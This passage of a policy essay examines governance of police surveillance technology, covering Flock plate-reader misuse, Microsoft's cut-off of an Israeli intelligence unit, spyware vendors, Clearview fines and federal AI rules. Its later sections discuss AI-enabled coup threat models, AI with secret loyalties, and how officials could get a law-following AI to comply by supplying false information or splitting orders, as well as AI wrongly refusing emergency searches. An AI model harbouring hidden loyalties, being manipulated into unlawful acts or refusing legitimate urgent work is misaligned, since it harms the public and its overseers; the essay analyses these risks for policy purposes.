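Prosecutors in the same state can also reach different results. Police in Cheektowaga, New York, suspended three employees who had used Flock to track a colleague over several months, but the district attorney's office found no crime, according to WKBW's *No charges for three Cheektowaga police employees who misused Flock camera data*. The Albany County investigator allegedly entered false reasons for her searches, and one of her two charges is falsifying business records. Requiring users to enter a reason for each search can therefore let prosecutors bring a case over a false entry, even where misuse of a plate reader is not itself an offence.

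After an outsider's tip, the Albany County sheriff's office audited every employee's searches, not just the investigator's, and suspended a member of its command staff as a result. It now audits searches monthly and requires a supervisor to approve them. Those changes would do more than one conviction to prevent another case, because they also affect officers who expect never to be caught.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

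The fullest public account of a developer disabling a government customer's service concerns military surveillance, not policing. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system reportedly captured millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much belonged to the unit.

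Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Earlier in 2025, a review found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had broken them. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. After the August report, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel might have concealed what they knew during the earlier review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*.

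For its second review, Microsoft examined only its own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September that the company had not looked at the stored data because it had promised its customers privacy. The records showed how much Azure storage Israel's defence ministry used in the Netherlands and that the ministry used AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. But billing records for storage can't show whether the stored files are phone calls. Smith conceded that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

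This evidence was enough for a suspension, though it would have been weak grounds for a punishment. Microsoft could reverse the suspension and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, for one unit in the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but the Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200. The company kept its cybersecurity work for Israel and its wider business with the military. Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

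The recordings had probably gone before Microsoft announced the shutdown, 50 days after the August article. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* that the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft's later summary cites only press reports about the planned transfer, so the company may not know where the data went. The shutdown denied the unit a supplier, but there is no evidence that it ended the surveillance.

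In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* attributes the departure directly to the review. The same month, EFF, Amnesty International and other groups urged Microsoft to publish its findings. Microsoft released a five-page summary on 4 June, stating that Covington's factual findings had not changed. The company promised stricter checks before national-security contracts, regular reviews of how it applies its policies, closer attention to employees' foreign security clearances, more staff guidance and a new way for employees to report concerns.

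The summary does not mention the departures. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* that the inquiry had examined whether some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. According to The Decoder, the defence ministry has moved much of its computing to Amazon and Google but wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

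Two things make a vendor's suspension more effective against a police department than against a wartime intelligence service. A city must follow purchasing rules before it can switch suppliers, and a plate-reader vendor already holds the search log, so it doesn't have to guess from storage bills how the system is being used. But the vendor's account managers may be former police officers with friends in the department, so someone else should investigate complaints about the department. A department that learns of an allegation from the newspaper could also copy its data before the vendor acts. To prevent this, the contract could require an outside official to approve bulk exports while an investigation is open, except for evidence due in court.

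### Cellebrite, Paragon and NSO

Three Israeli companies that sell tools for getting into phones have also said they cut off government customers. Outsiders could check the evidence of misuse far more easily than they could check the cut-offs.

Cellebrite sells devices that unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used these devices on the phones of journalists and activists, and had then installed spyware on some of them. Amnesty published technical traces from the phones, which other experts could assess. In February 2025 Cellebrite said it had stopped the "relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products. It did not name them, so a Serbian activist could not tell whether the police who had taken her phone still had a working device. Such a device does not need a permanent internet connection, which makes it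 harder to shut off than a cloud account.

Paragon sells Graphite, spyware that can read messages on a phone. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified roughly 90 people, including the Italian journalist Francesco Cancellato, that they had been targeted with it. The Guardian reported within days that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy, but the Italian government denied it. In June a parliamentary committee found that Italy's intelligence services had lawfully targeted some migrant-rights activists, but found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato. The committee described the end of the contract as a joint decision.

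Paragon disagreed, saying it had offered the government a way to check whether anyone had used the system against the journalist, and had ended the contracts because the authorities declined. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed Graphite infections on two other journalists' phones that month, but could not identify which customer was responsible. There is no agreed account of who used the spyware against journalists or why the contracts ended.

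NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, said in 2021 that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, at a cost of more than $100 million in revenue. It did not name them. Nobody outside the company could check whether those customers had lost access, or how many others had misused Pegasus and kept their access.

One case is better documented because it reached a court. In 2021 the High Court in London found that agents of Dubai's ruler had hacked the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and people close to her. A Citizen Lab researcher had supplied technical evidence of the hacking, which the judge could test. NSO told the court that it had ended a customer's contract after investigating, but the court had only NSO's statement as evidence of this.

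When a police vendor suspends an agency, it could send a state inspector the agency's name, the reason, the time access ended and a log showing no later searches. This would cost the vendor little. The inspector could withhold the agency's name from the public during a criminal investigation.

### Evanston's cameras

A vendor's equipment may stay in place even when a city wants to leave the vendor. Evanston, Illinois, had 19 Flock cameras under a contract due to run until 2029. After the state's audit exposed the border agency's access, Evanston deactivated all 19 on 26 August 2025 and gave notice that the contract would end on 26 September.

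Biometric Update reports that cameras began to disappear from their poles during the notice period, but residents then noticed that some had returned. The city said Flock had reinstalled them without permission, and sent a cease-and-desist order on 18 September. Flock replied that the cameras were inactive and promised to remove them while the two sides discussed the contract. The last two stayed up until March 2026, when Flock took them down after a local news organisation asked about them.

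It is less clear whether Flock had a right to dispute Evanston's decision to end the contract. *City of Evanston*, published by the campaign site Stop Flock, quotes the city as calling the disclosure of data a breach that "cannot be cured". Contracts often give a vendor time to fix a breach before the customer can leave, so Evanston may have used that wording to answer a demand for more time. Even so, a disagreement about fees gave Flock no obvious reason to put cameras back on public streets.

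Other cities have struggled to switch off Flock cameras. In Verona, Wisconsin, Flock told the city not to take down its three cameras, and a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely, according to emails in 404 Media's *Flock objects to our removing their equipment*. The mayor told the Wisconsin Examiner that he was certain they still worked. The city covered them with bin bags, as Dayton and Evanston had done. Central Current's *Syracuse police moved to unplug Flock Safety scanners* reports that police in Syracuse, New York, unplugged the readers after Flock failed to act on two notices. A vendor that can in theory disable its cameras remotely may not be able to do so for every camera, or its staff may not know how.

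A city can avoid most of these problems by leaving in this order:

1. Save the evidence. Export the search log, the sharing list, the settings and any records needed in open cases before telling the vendor. Dayton budgeted $30,000 to audit its camera logs, according to Fortune's *Why are Ohio city workers covering Flock cameras* (2026), and an audit like that needs logs that still exist.
2. Give notice in writing. Cite the contract clause, state whether the vendor has time to fix the breach, and give the exit dates.
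3. End all sharing with outside agencies and remove every login except one administrator's. Include links to other vendors' software.
4. Turn the cameras off and test them. Drive a city car past each one and check that no record appears. If one does, cover the camera or cut its power, after getting legal and electrical advice.
5. Close the last login once the test is complete.
6. List every camera by serial number and pole. Withdraw permission to work on the street except to remove equipment, and inspect the poles until the last camera has gone.
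7. Get a signed statement that the vendor has deleted the data and its backups. Ask partner agencies to delete copies that they don't need for a case.

The order of these steps matters because a city that closes its last login before doing the rest can't check whether the cameras still work. None of the steps can recover information that an outside officer has already read, which is a good reason to end data sharing before arguing about the camera poles.

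### Clearview AI's European fines

A regulator can penalize a vendor heavily and still be unable to stop it. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial-recognition database from billions of online photographs and sells searches of it to police. European data protection authorities found that the company had collected images of people's faces unlawfully.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
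| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with further penalties possible |

These fines add up to €95.7 million, but Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. The company says it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that EU law doesn't apply to it. It has no obvious European assets for a regulator to seize, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. The French regulator fined Clearview a second time for ignoring its first order.

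Britain's data protection regulator also fined the company £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled that fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. Even if the regulator wins, it would still face the problem of collecting the money.

Regulators have had more success with the police who use the product. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview unlawfully. That was less than 1% of the Dutch fine, but the Swedish police could not claim to be outside Swedish law. A regulator dealing with a foreign vendor should therefore also issue orders to the local forces that use its product.

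Pressure on individuals may also work, because an executive who wants to travel to Europe may care more about an arrest warrant than the company does about an unpaid fine. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Neither effort had produced a publicly reported penalty by the end of November 2026.

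### Does an off-switch endanger the public?

Police chiefs worry about losing a tool their detectives depend on. Jay McDonald, a police chief in Marion, called Flock the biggest crime-fighting tool of his career and said losing it would be "a serious blow to public safety", according to Police1's *Flock sets 7-day default for ALPR data, adds mandatory misuse safeguards*. A vendor might shut off a department's access over an unpaid bill, or a hacker might steal the access needed to do so. The Pentagon's fear of supplier interference was a stronger form of the same worry.

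Flock says its technology helped locate about 10,000 missing people last year across roughly 6,000 communities. At that rate, if average communities lost their license plate readers for 30 days each, Flock would help find about one fewer missing person for every seven suspensions. The true loss is probably lower, since police would have found some of these people anyway. But the estimate leaves out stolen cars and violent suspects, and a big city would lose much more than a village.

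If Flock switched off every customer at once, about 27 missing-person cases a day would lose Flock's help. The objection is therefore strong against shutting down the whole network but fairly weak against suspending one officer, because his colleagues can run his urgent searches. A vendor should need much better evidence, and approval from more people, to disable a thousand departments than to lock one account.

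A vendor with a complaint about fees or paperwork can give a department 30 days to fix the problem before suspending service. It shouldn't do so when outsiders are reading data without permission, because each day of notice adds to the harm and gives a dishonest customer time to copy what it wants. For serious misuse, the vendor should cut off the affected function at once, preserve the log, and give notice only before ending the rest of the service.

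Most investigations also require only a partial suspension. A department could suspend officers' searches for a week, since a stalker usually needs those, and keep alerts from the state's list. It should also block new entries on its own list, because an officer who can't search could still add his former partner's plate and receive alerts. After firing three officers, Gwinnett County, Georgia, kept searches available but required supervisors to approve them in advance. It also ordered retraining and cut data retention from 30 days to 15, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*.

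Departments can also prepare a fallback. Los Angeles was able to suspend Flock's 138 cameras partly because it had plate readers from two other vendors. A small town can't afford several vendors, but it can arrange for the county sheriff to run urgent searches, with the town's officer and case number recorded in the log. The agreement with the sheriff should exclude anyone the town has suspended, or they will regain access through the sheriff. If report-writing software is suspended, officers can type their reports as they used to.

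A plan that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed. A department could switch off its plate readers for one quiet shift a year, have officers work through a mock kidnapping without them, and time how long the sheriff takes to answer. The drill would take a few hours of staff time. If the answer takes 40 minutes, the chief will know what to fix before a vendor, a judge or a hacker turns the system off.

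## Limiting what the central authority can order

Stronger central command reduces misuse by local officers but increases the harm that a dishonest central authority can do. The police chief in Braselton used his access to follow two people, but the head of a national agency with control of the same network could follow everyone who attended a protest. A vendor that can suspend an officer's access for stalking can also suspend it for refusing an unlawful order, and a state that can remove federal agencies from every town's cameras in an afternoon could put them back just as quickly. Central command also takes decisions away from the chiefs and clerks who might have objected.

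### Whether software replaces the people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. According to the summary published by Forethought, the research group behind the report, the argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. No police product comes close. But the core of the reasoning also applies to policing, and it has four premises:

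1. Rulers depend on many people to carry out their orders.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or alert the public, which limits what rulers attempt.
3. AI can take over those people's work.
4. The AI will obey the few people who control it.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff to watch some 16 million people.

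It is less certain that those people will refuse. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the East German government fell soon afterwards. But in 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered his roughly 500 men the chance to stay out of a massacre of Jews at Józefów, in Poland, and only about a dozen accepted at first. Local refusal can also be wrong. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and the president had to send federal troops to escort them in.

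Software has already taken over much of the work of surveillance. A clerk working full time and writing down one license plate every five seconds would record about 115,000 a month. Matching the 20 billion monthly scans from Flock's plate readers would take roughly 174,000 clerks, almost twice the Stasi's staff. But a plate reader can't stop a car or arrest anyone. Current systems direct officers to do that, and the officers can still refuse.

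Officers directed by software may be less likely to refuse, however, because an officer who sees only a lead can't easily tell whether the operation behind it is lawful. In a lawsuit over immigration arrests in Oregon, ICE officers described an app called Elite, which maps people with an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that this could include people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens. One officer testified that the leads were generally "not accurate". In Woodburn, officers ran a van's plate, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

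Today's enforcement systems carry out the orders of whoever controls their settings, because software that compares license plates with a list can't assess why a plate is on it. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. Nobody has publicly documented this in a police product.

A ruler who wanted to misuse plate readers would therefore still need officers, but fewer than before, and each would know less about what the work was for. The argument is much stronger when a system imposes the penalty itself, for instance by cancelling a travel pass, because no officer has to act.

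### A federal watchlist on a city's cameras

A central agency can use local equipment without giving any local official an order. The FBI's National Crime Information Center distributes watchlists of stolen cars, missing people and other categories to police across the country. One category is called "Immigration Violator". EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains how it reaches a city's cameras:

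1. ICE adds a person to the list, and includes a plate number if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person may be driving that vehicle. No other agency may add or maintain entries.
2. The FBI sends the list to local agencies along with its other lists.
3. Each agency picks the categories it wants from a drop-down menu in Flock's administrative software.
4. If the agency has picked Immigration Violator, it gets an alert when a camera reads a listed plate.

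Flock told EFF that ICE itself gets no alert. A local officer therefore still decides whether to phone ICE, stop the car, or do neither. This discretion is a weaker safeguard where the officer's department works with ICE. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that ICE has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions.

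The police department in Sparks, Nevada, lists immigration enforcement on its public web page as a prohibited use of its plate readers, but records obtained by EFF show that the department uses the immigration list. EFF argues that using the list is itself immigration enforcement. That is mostly right, because many entries are based on administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. But the list also includes people deported for drug trafficking or serious violent crimes, and returning after deportation is a federal offence. A city that bars only civil immigration enforcement might want alerts for some of these people, but the menu appears to offer the list only as a whole.

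It isn't clear how many cities are in the same position. EFF had sent dozens of requests and received answers from 13 agencies, some of which had the category switched off. Police in Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, refused to say.

An agency can turn this category off by unticking one box, without losing its alerts for stolen cars and missing people. EFF warns that a new policy, a new administrator or a mistake could turn it back on. A city should therefore list the permitted categories in its written policy and check the software's settings against that list every month. It should also ask Flock whether partner agencies can run their own watchlists against the city's cameras, because the box may control only the alerts its own officers receive.

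### A central agency that checks itself

A city can untick a box, but it can't control tools that a federal agency runs for itself. The main safeguards for those tools come from M-25-21, a memorandum to all federal agencies from Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for identifying suspects, biometric identification, or tracking private vehicles over time in public places is high-impact, so it covers plate readers, unlike the EU AI Act's high-risk list.

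An agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the impact assessment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements. These rules are demanding, but an agency can avoid them in several ways.

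| Way out | Who decides | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Waive a requirement because it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | The agency's own Chief AI Officer | Renewal every year, a report to OMB within 30 days, and a public summary |
| Call the system a pilot | The Chief AI Officer certifies it | The pilot must be limited in scale and duration; safeguards apply "where practicable" |
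| Decide that a presumed high-impact system isn't one | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | OMB can ask for the file, and the agency must publish a summary |

OMB learns of waivers, but they don't need its approval. The agency's head chooses the Chief AI Officer, who must also promote AI within the agency. The reviewer works for the agency too. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone a system misidentifies can't rely on it in court.

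Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE has used since 20 May 2025, shows how much depends on the agency's own diligence. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection, whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches. In January 2026, the *AI Use Case Inventory*, the Department of Homeland Security's public list of its AI systems, classed the app as both high-impact and deployed. It listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and appeal process as "in progress". Officers had by then been using the app for about eight months, although the rules require testing to be completed before deployment. ICE also stated that it had not tested the matching models, because they belonged to Customs and Border Protection.

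FedScoop, a news site on government technology, pointed out in January that the department would have to stop using Mobile Fortify if it didn't finish this work by April. The department didn't update its inventory again until July, so in April nobody outside government could tell from the inventory whether the app met the rules or should have been switched off. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the July version generally filled in the missing safeguards for high-impact systems.

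The July update also moved another ICE tool, which captures and analyses licence plates, back to pilot status, although the department said the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted every entry about the tool's safeguards. The tool may be a small trial. But an agency that has fallen behind on its safeguards can avoid most of them by relabelling a tool as a pilot, and the official who certifies the change works for the same agency.

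Privacy law wasn't a much better check. In a November 2025 letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition complained that ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify.

Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government on 12 January 2026, arguing that the Department of Homeland Security has exceeded its legal authority by using, on city streets, biometric tools designed for border crossings (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*). They also allege that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times and that the department keeps the data for up to 15 years, including data on children and citizens (Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*). At an illustrative error rate of one in 1,000, 100,000 scans would misidentify 100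 people. In January, ICE was still setting up a way for misidentified people to appeal.

By the end of November 2026 there was no public report of a ruling on the app in that case. The Oregon court did restrict arrests, however, when Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction on 27 February after finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests in Oregon without warrants. Such an order limits what officers may do regardless of which app they use, but the government can keep collecting facial data.

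Members of Congress proposed two bills. One, from January, would confine the department's mobile biometric apps to ports of entry and require it to destroy citizens' data. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition* predicted that it would die in committee for lack of Republican votes. The other, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would ban facial recognition at ICE and Customs and Border Protection and let individuals and state attorneys general sue, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), an announcement from Representative Pramila Jayapal's office. Neither is known to have passed.

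The department planned to extend the technology to local police. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies might receive an app to check immigration status. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported for NPR that some local police had access to such an app by 19 June. A city can forbid its officers to use the app, but it can't change the app's threshold, database or retention period.

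Central records can also discourage the people who raise alarms. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that Maine court records show how ICE's data on individuals can feed Customs and Border Protection's screening of travellers. Few people will keep watching arrests if they think it will get them questioned at the border.

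### The red codes in Henan

Central power did not cause one of the clearest known cases in which officials turned a government system against its critics. In April 2022, four rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Many depositors planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand it back. At the time, China required people to show a health code on their phones to board trains or enter buildings. A red code was supposed to indicate a Covid risk and could put them in quarantine. In June, depositors with no known exposure to the virus found that their codes had turned red.

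The city's disciplinary authorities found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code sent to them. The authorities blamed two city officials for the decision and punished five people in total, including a manager at a city data company. The most senior lost his party and government posts, and the others received lighter disciplinary penalties. The city announced no criminal charges.

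This case fits Davidson and colleagues' argument better than any American plate reader case does. A handful of people could restrict the movements of 1,317 others because the system applied the penalty automatically. The guards at stations and hotels didn't have to agree to punish bank customers. They saw a red screen and had no way to know it was false.

The abuse came to light within days because the victims could see it. Depositors compared their phones, noticed that people with money in the same banks had red codes, and posted about it online. The national outcry forced the city to investigate. Drivers can't see when an officer looks up their plates, so the same abuse of a plate reader could continue for years. A legislature could make such abuse easier to detect by requiring agencies to notify people of searches once an investigation ends.

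The Henan case also weakens the idea that local officials protect people from the central government, because local officials committed the abuse, and staff at the city's data bureau and its contractor went along with it. Public pressure and the inquiry stopped officials from using health codes against the depositors, but did not make it safe for them to protest. On 10 July, men in plain clothes beat depositors who were protesting outside a bank in Zhengzhou, while uniformed police stood by.

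### What could restrain the centre

A legislature can prevent this kind of abuse without slowing down every central decision. It can let the centre narrow the use of a system at once, for example by removing a category from a watchlist, and require outside consent only for orders that widen it. Suspensions also narrow use, but a central agency could suspend a police department for exposing the agency's own misconduct, so any suspended department should be able to appeal to an outside body within days.

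| Remedy | Cost in speed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two independent bodies | Hours or days, unless approval can follow an emergency | One person can appoint or dismiss both |
| Logs held outside the chain of command | Almost none | Nobody with authority reads them, or staff work off the record |
| Court authorisation | Hours for an urgent request; months for a contested case | The judge hears only one side, or the agency issues its own warrants |
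| Local power to withdraw | Minutes, but ordinary investigations also lose data | Another agency, a vendor's mistake or a federal tool supplies the same access |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Seconds, plus the time lost to mistaken refusals | False information, orders split into harmless parts, or a different model |

Dual approval works only if the two bodies are independent. Suppose each would wrongly approve one improper order in ten. If they judge separately, both will approve only one in 100. But if one person pressures both into approving 5% of improper orders, about 6% will get through. The Chief AI Officer and the in-house reviewer under M-25-21 answer to the same agency head, so they count as little more than one check. Even when the two bodies are independent, dual approval blocks some proper orders. If each body wrongly refuses 5% of them, nearly 10% will be blocked.

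A government can also remove an independent overseer. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Removal would be harder if overseers had fixed terms and could be dismissed only with a court's consent. Different branches or levels of government should appoint the two bodies.

A log held outside the chain of command adds the least delay of these remedies, since copying an entry takes a fraction of a second. It should cover officers' searches and also orders from senior officials, including who added a watchlist category and who approved it. Tamper-evident records make later changes detectable, but they don't stop a minister from giving an unrecorded instruction by telephone. Someone whom the central agency can't overrule also needs to read the log. If the agency can declare the log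 secret, the outside copy may not protect anyone until a new government takes office.

Courts can refuse an order before it takes effect, but judges can't review every search. At ten minutes each, checking the 59,000 searches a day in USA TODAY's count would occupy more than 1,200 judges. Courts should authorise the orders that affect many people or follow one person for a long time, such as a new watchlist category or a month's tracking of a journalist. Even then, a judge who hears only the government's side may approve nearly everything. From 1979 to 2012, the court that authorises secret American intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. Its defenders say officials withdrew or rewrote weak applications first, which is probably true of some. Appointing a lawyer to argue against each application would make approval better evidence that an order is justified, but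 would add a delay of a day or two.

An agency can also avoid going to a judge by using a document that is called a warrant but that no judge has signed, such as ICE's administrative warrants. A law that requires "a warrant" should therefore say that a judge must sign it.

American cities have an unusually strong right to withdraw. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that the federal government can't order local officers to run a federal programme. In July 2025 a federal judge in Chicago rejected the Trump administration's challenge to state and city policies that bar police from civil immigration enforcement. A city in a country with a more centralised constitution may have no such right, and a national police force could order it to keep its cameras connected.

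A city that withdraws from a data-sharing network may also find that outside agencies can still search its data. Kaste (2025) reported for NPR on a sharp rise in federal searches of local plate data, including in states that restrict such sharing. San Diego's police learned in June 2025 that their data had been open to other California departments by mistake, which Flock blamed on a "miscommunication on implementation". A month after leaving a network, a city should therefore ask the vendor for a log of outside searches and confirm that it is empty. The city can't stop a federal agency from using a neighbouring sheriff's cameras, or the agency's own app, on the city's streets. Federal officials may also threaten to withhold grants, and a small town that depends on that money may give in.

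The newest proposal, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers design AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to refuse orders that break the law. It regards the alternative, "AI henchmen" that obey both lawful and unlawful orders, as especially dangerous when they work for governments. The proposal addresses the fear that AI will replace officials who might refuse such orders. Human police are sometimes able to refuse, so AI systems that replace them should be able to as well.

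The idea suits systems that understand instructions, but it hardly applies to a plate reader, which can't judge why a plate is on a list. An agent that managed Zhengzhou's health codes could have refused an order to give bank depositors red codes. But if an official had told it that the same 1,317 people had been near an infected passenger, it would probably have complied. An official could also ask one system to list the depositors and another to flag a list of names, without revealing the whole plan to either. An agent with access to test results could catch some lies about infections, though it would then hold private medical data on everyone in the city.

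A model that wrongly refused an emergency search as unlawful could delay the rescue of a kidnapped child, so a duty officer would need a quick way to appeal the refusal to a judge or inspector. Refusals would provide little protection against unlawful orders from the officer's own commander if that commander could override them.

A government that dislikes a model's limits can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful uses". Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company's model, which might have a secret loyalty, controls all of them. But this policy also lets a dishonest official choose whichever model will obey him. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every supplier's model to pass the same refusal tests before it is sold, and by authorizing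 an outside body to repeat them after each update.

The contract should also state which rules the model follows for which data, and which court settles conflicts between them. A federal search for a driver's immigration status may be legal under federal law but forbidden on a city's own system. If the model follows only the federal agency's lawyers, the city loses its protection, but if it follows every local rule, a town could block a lawful murder investigation. The supplier should test the model on such cases before an officer relies on it.
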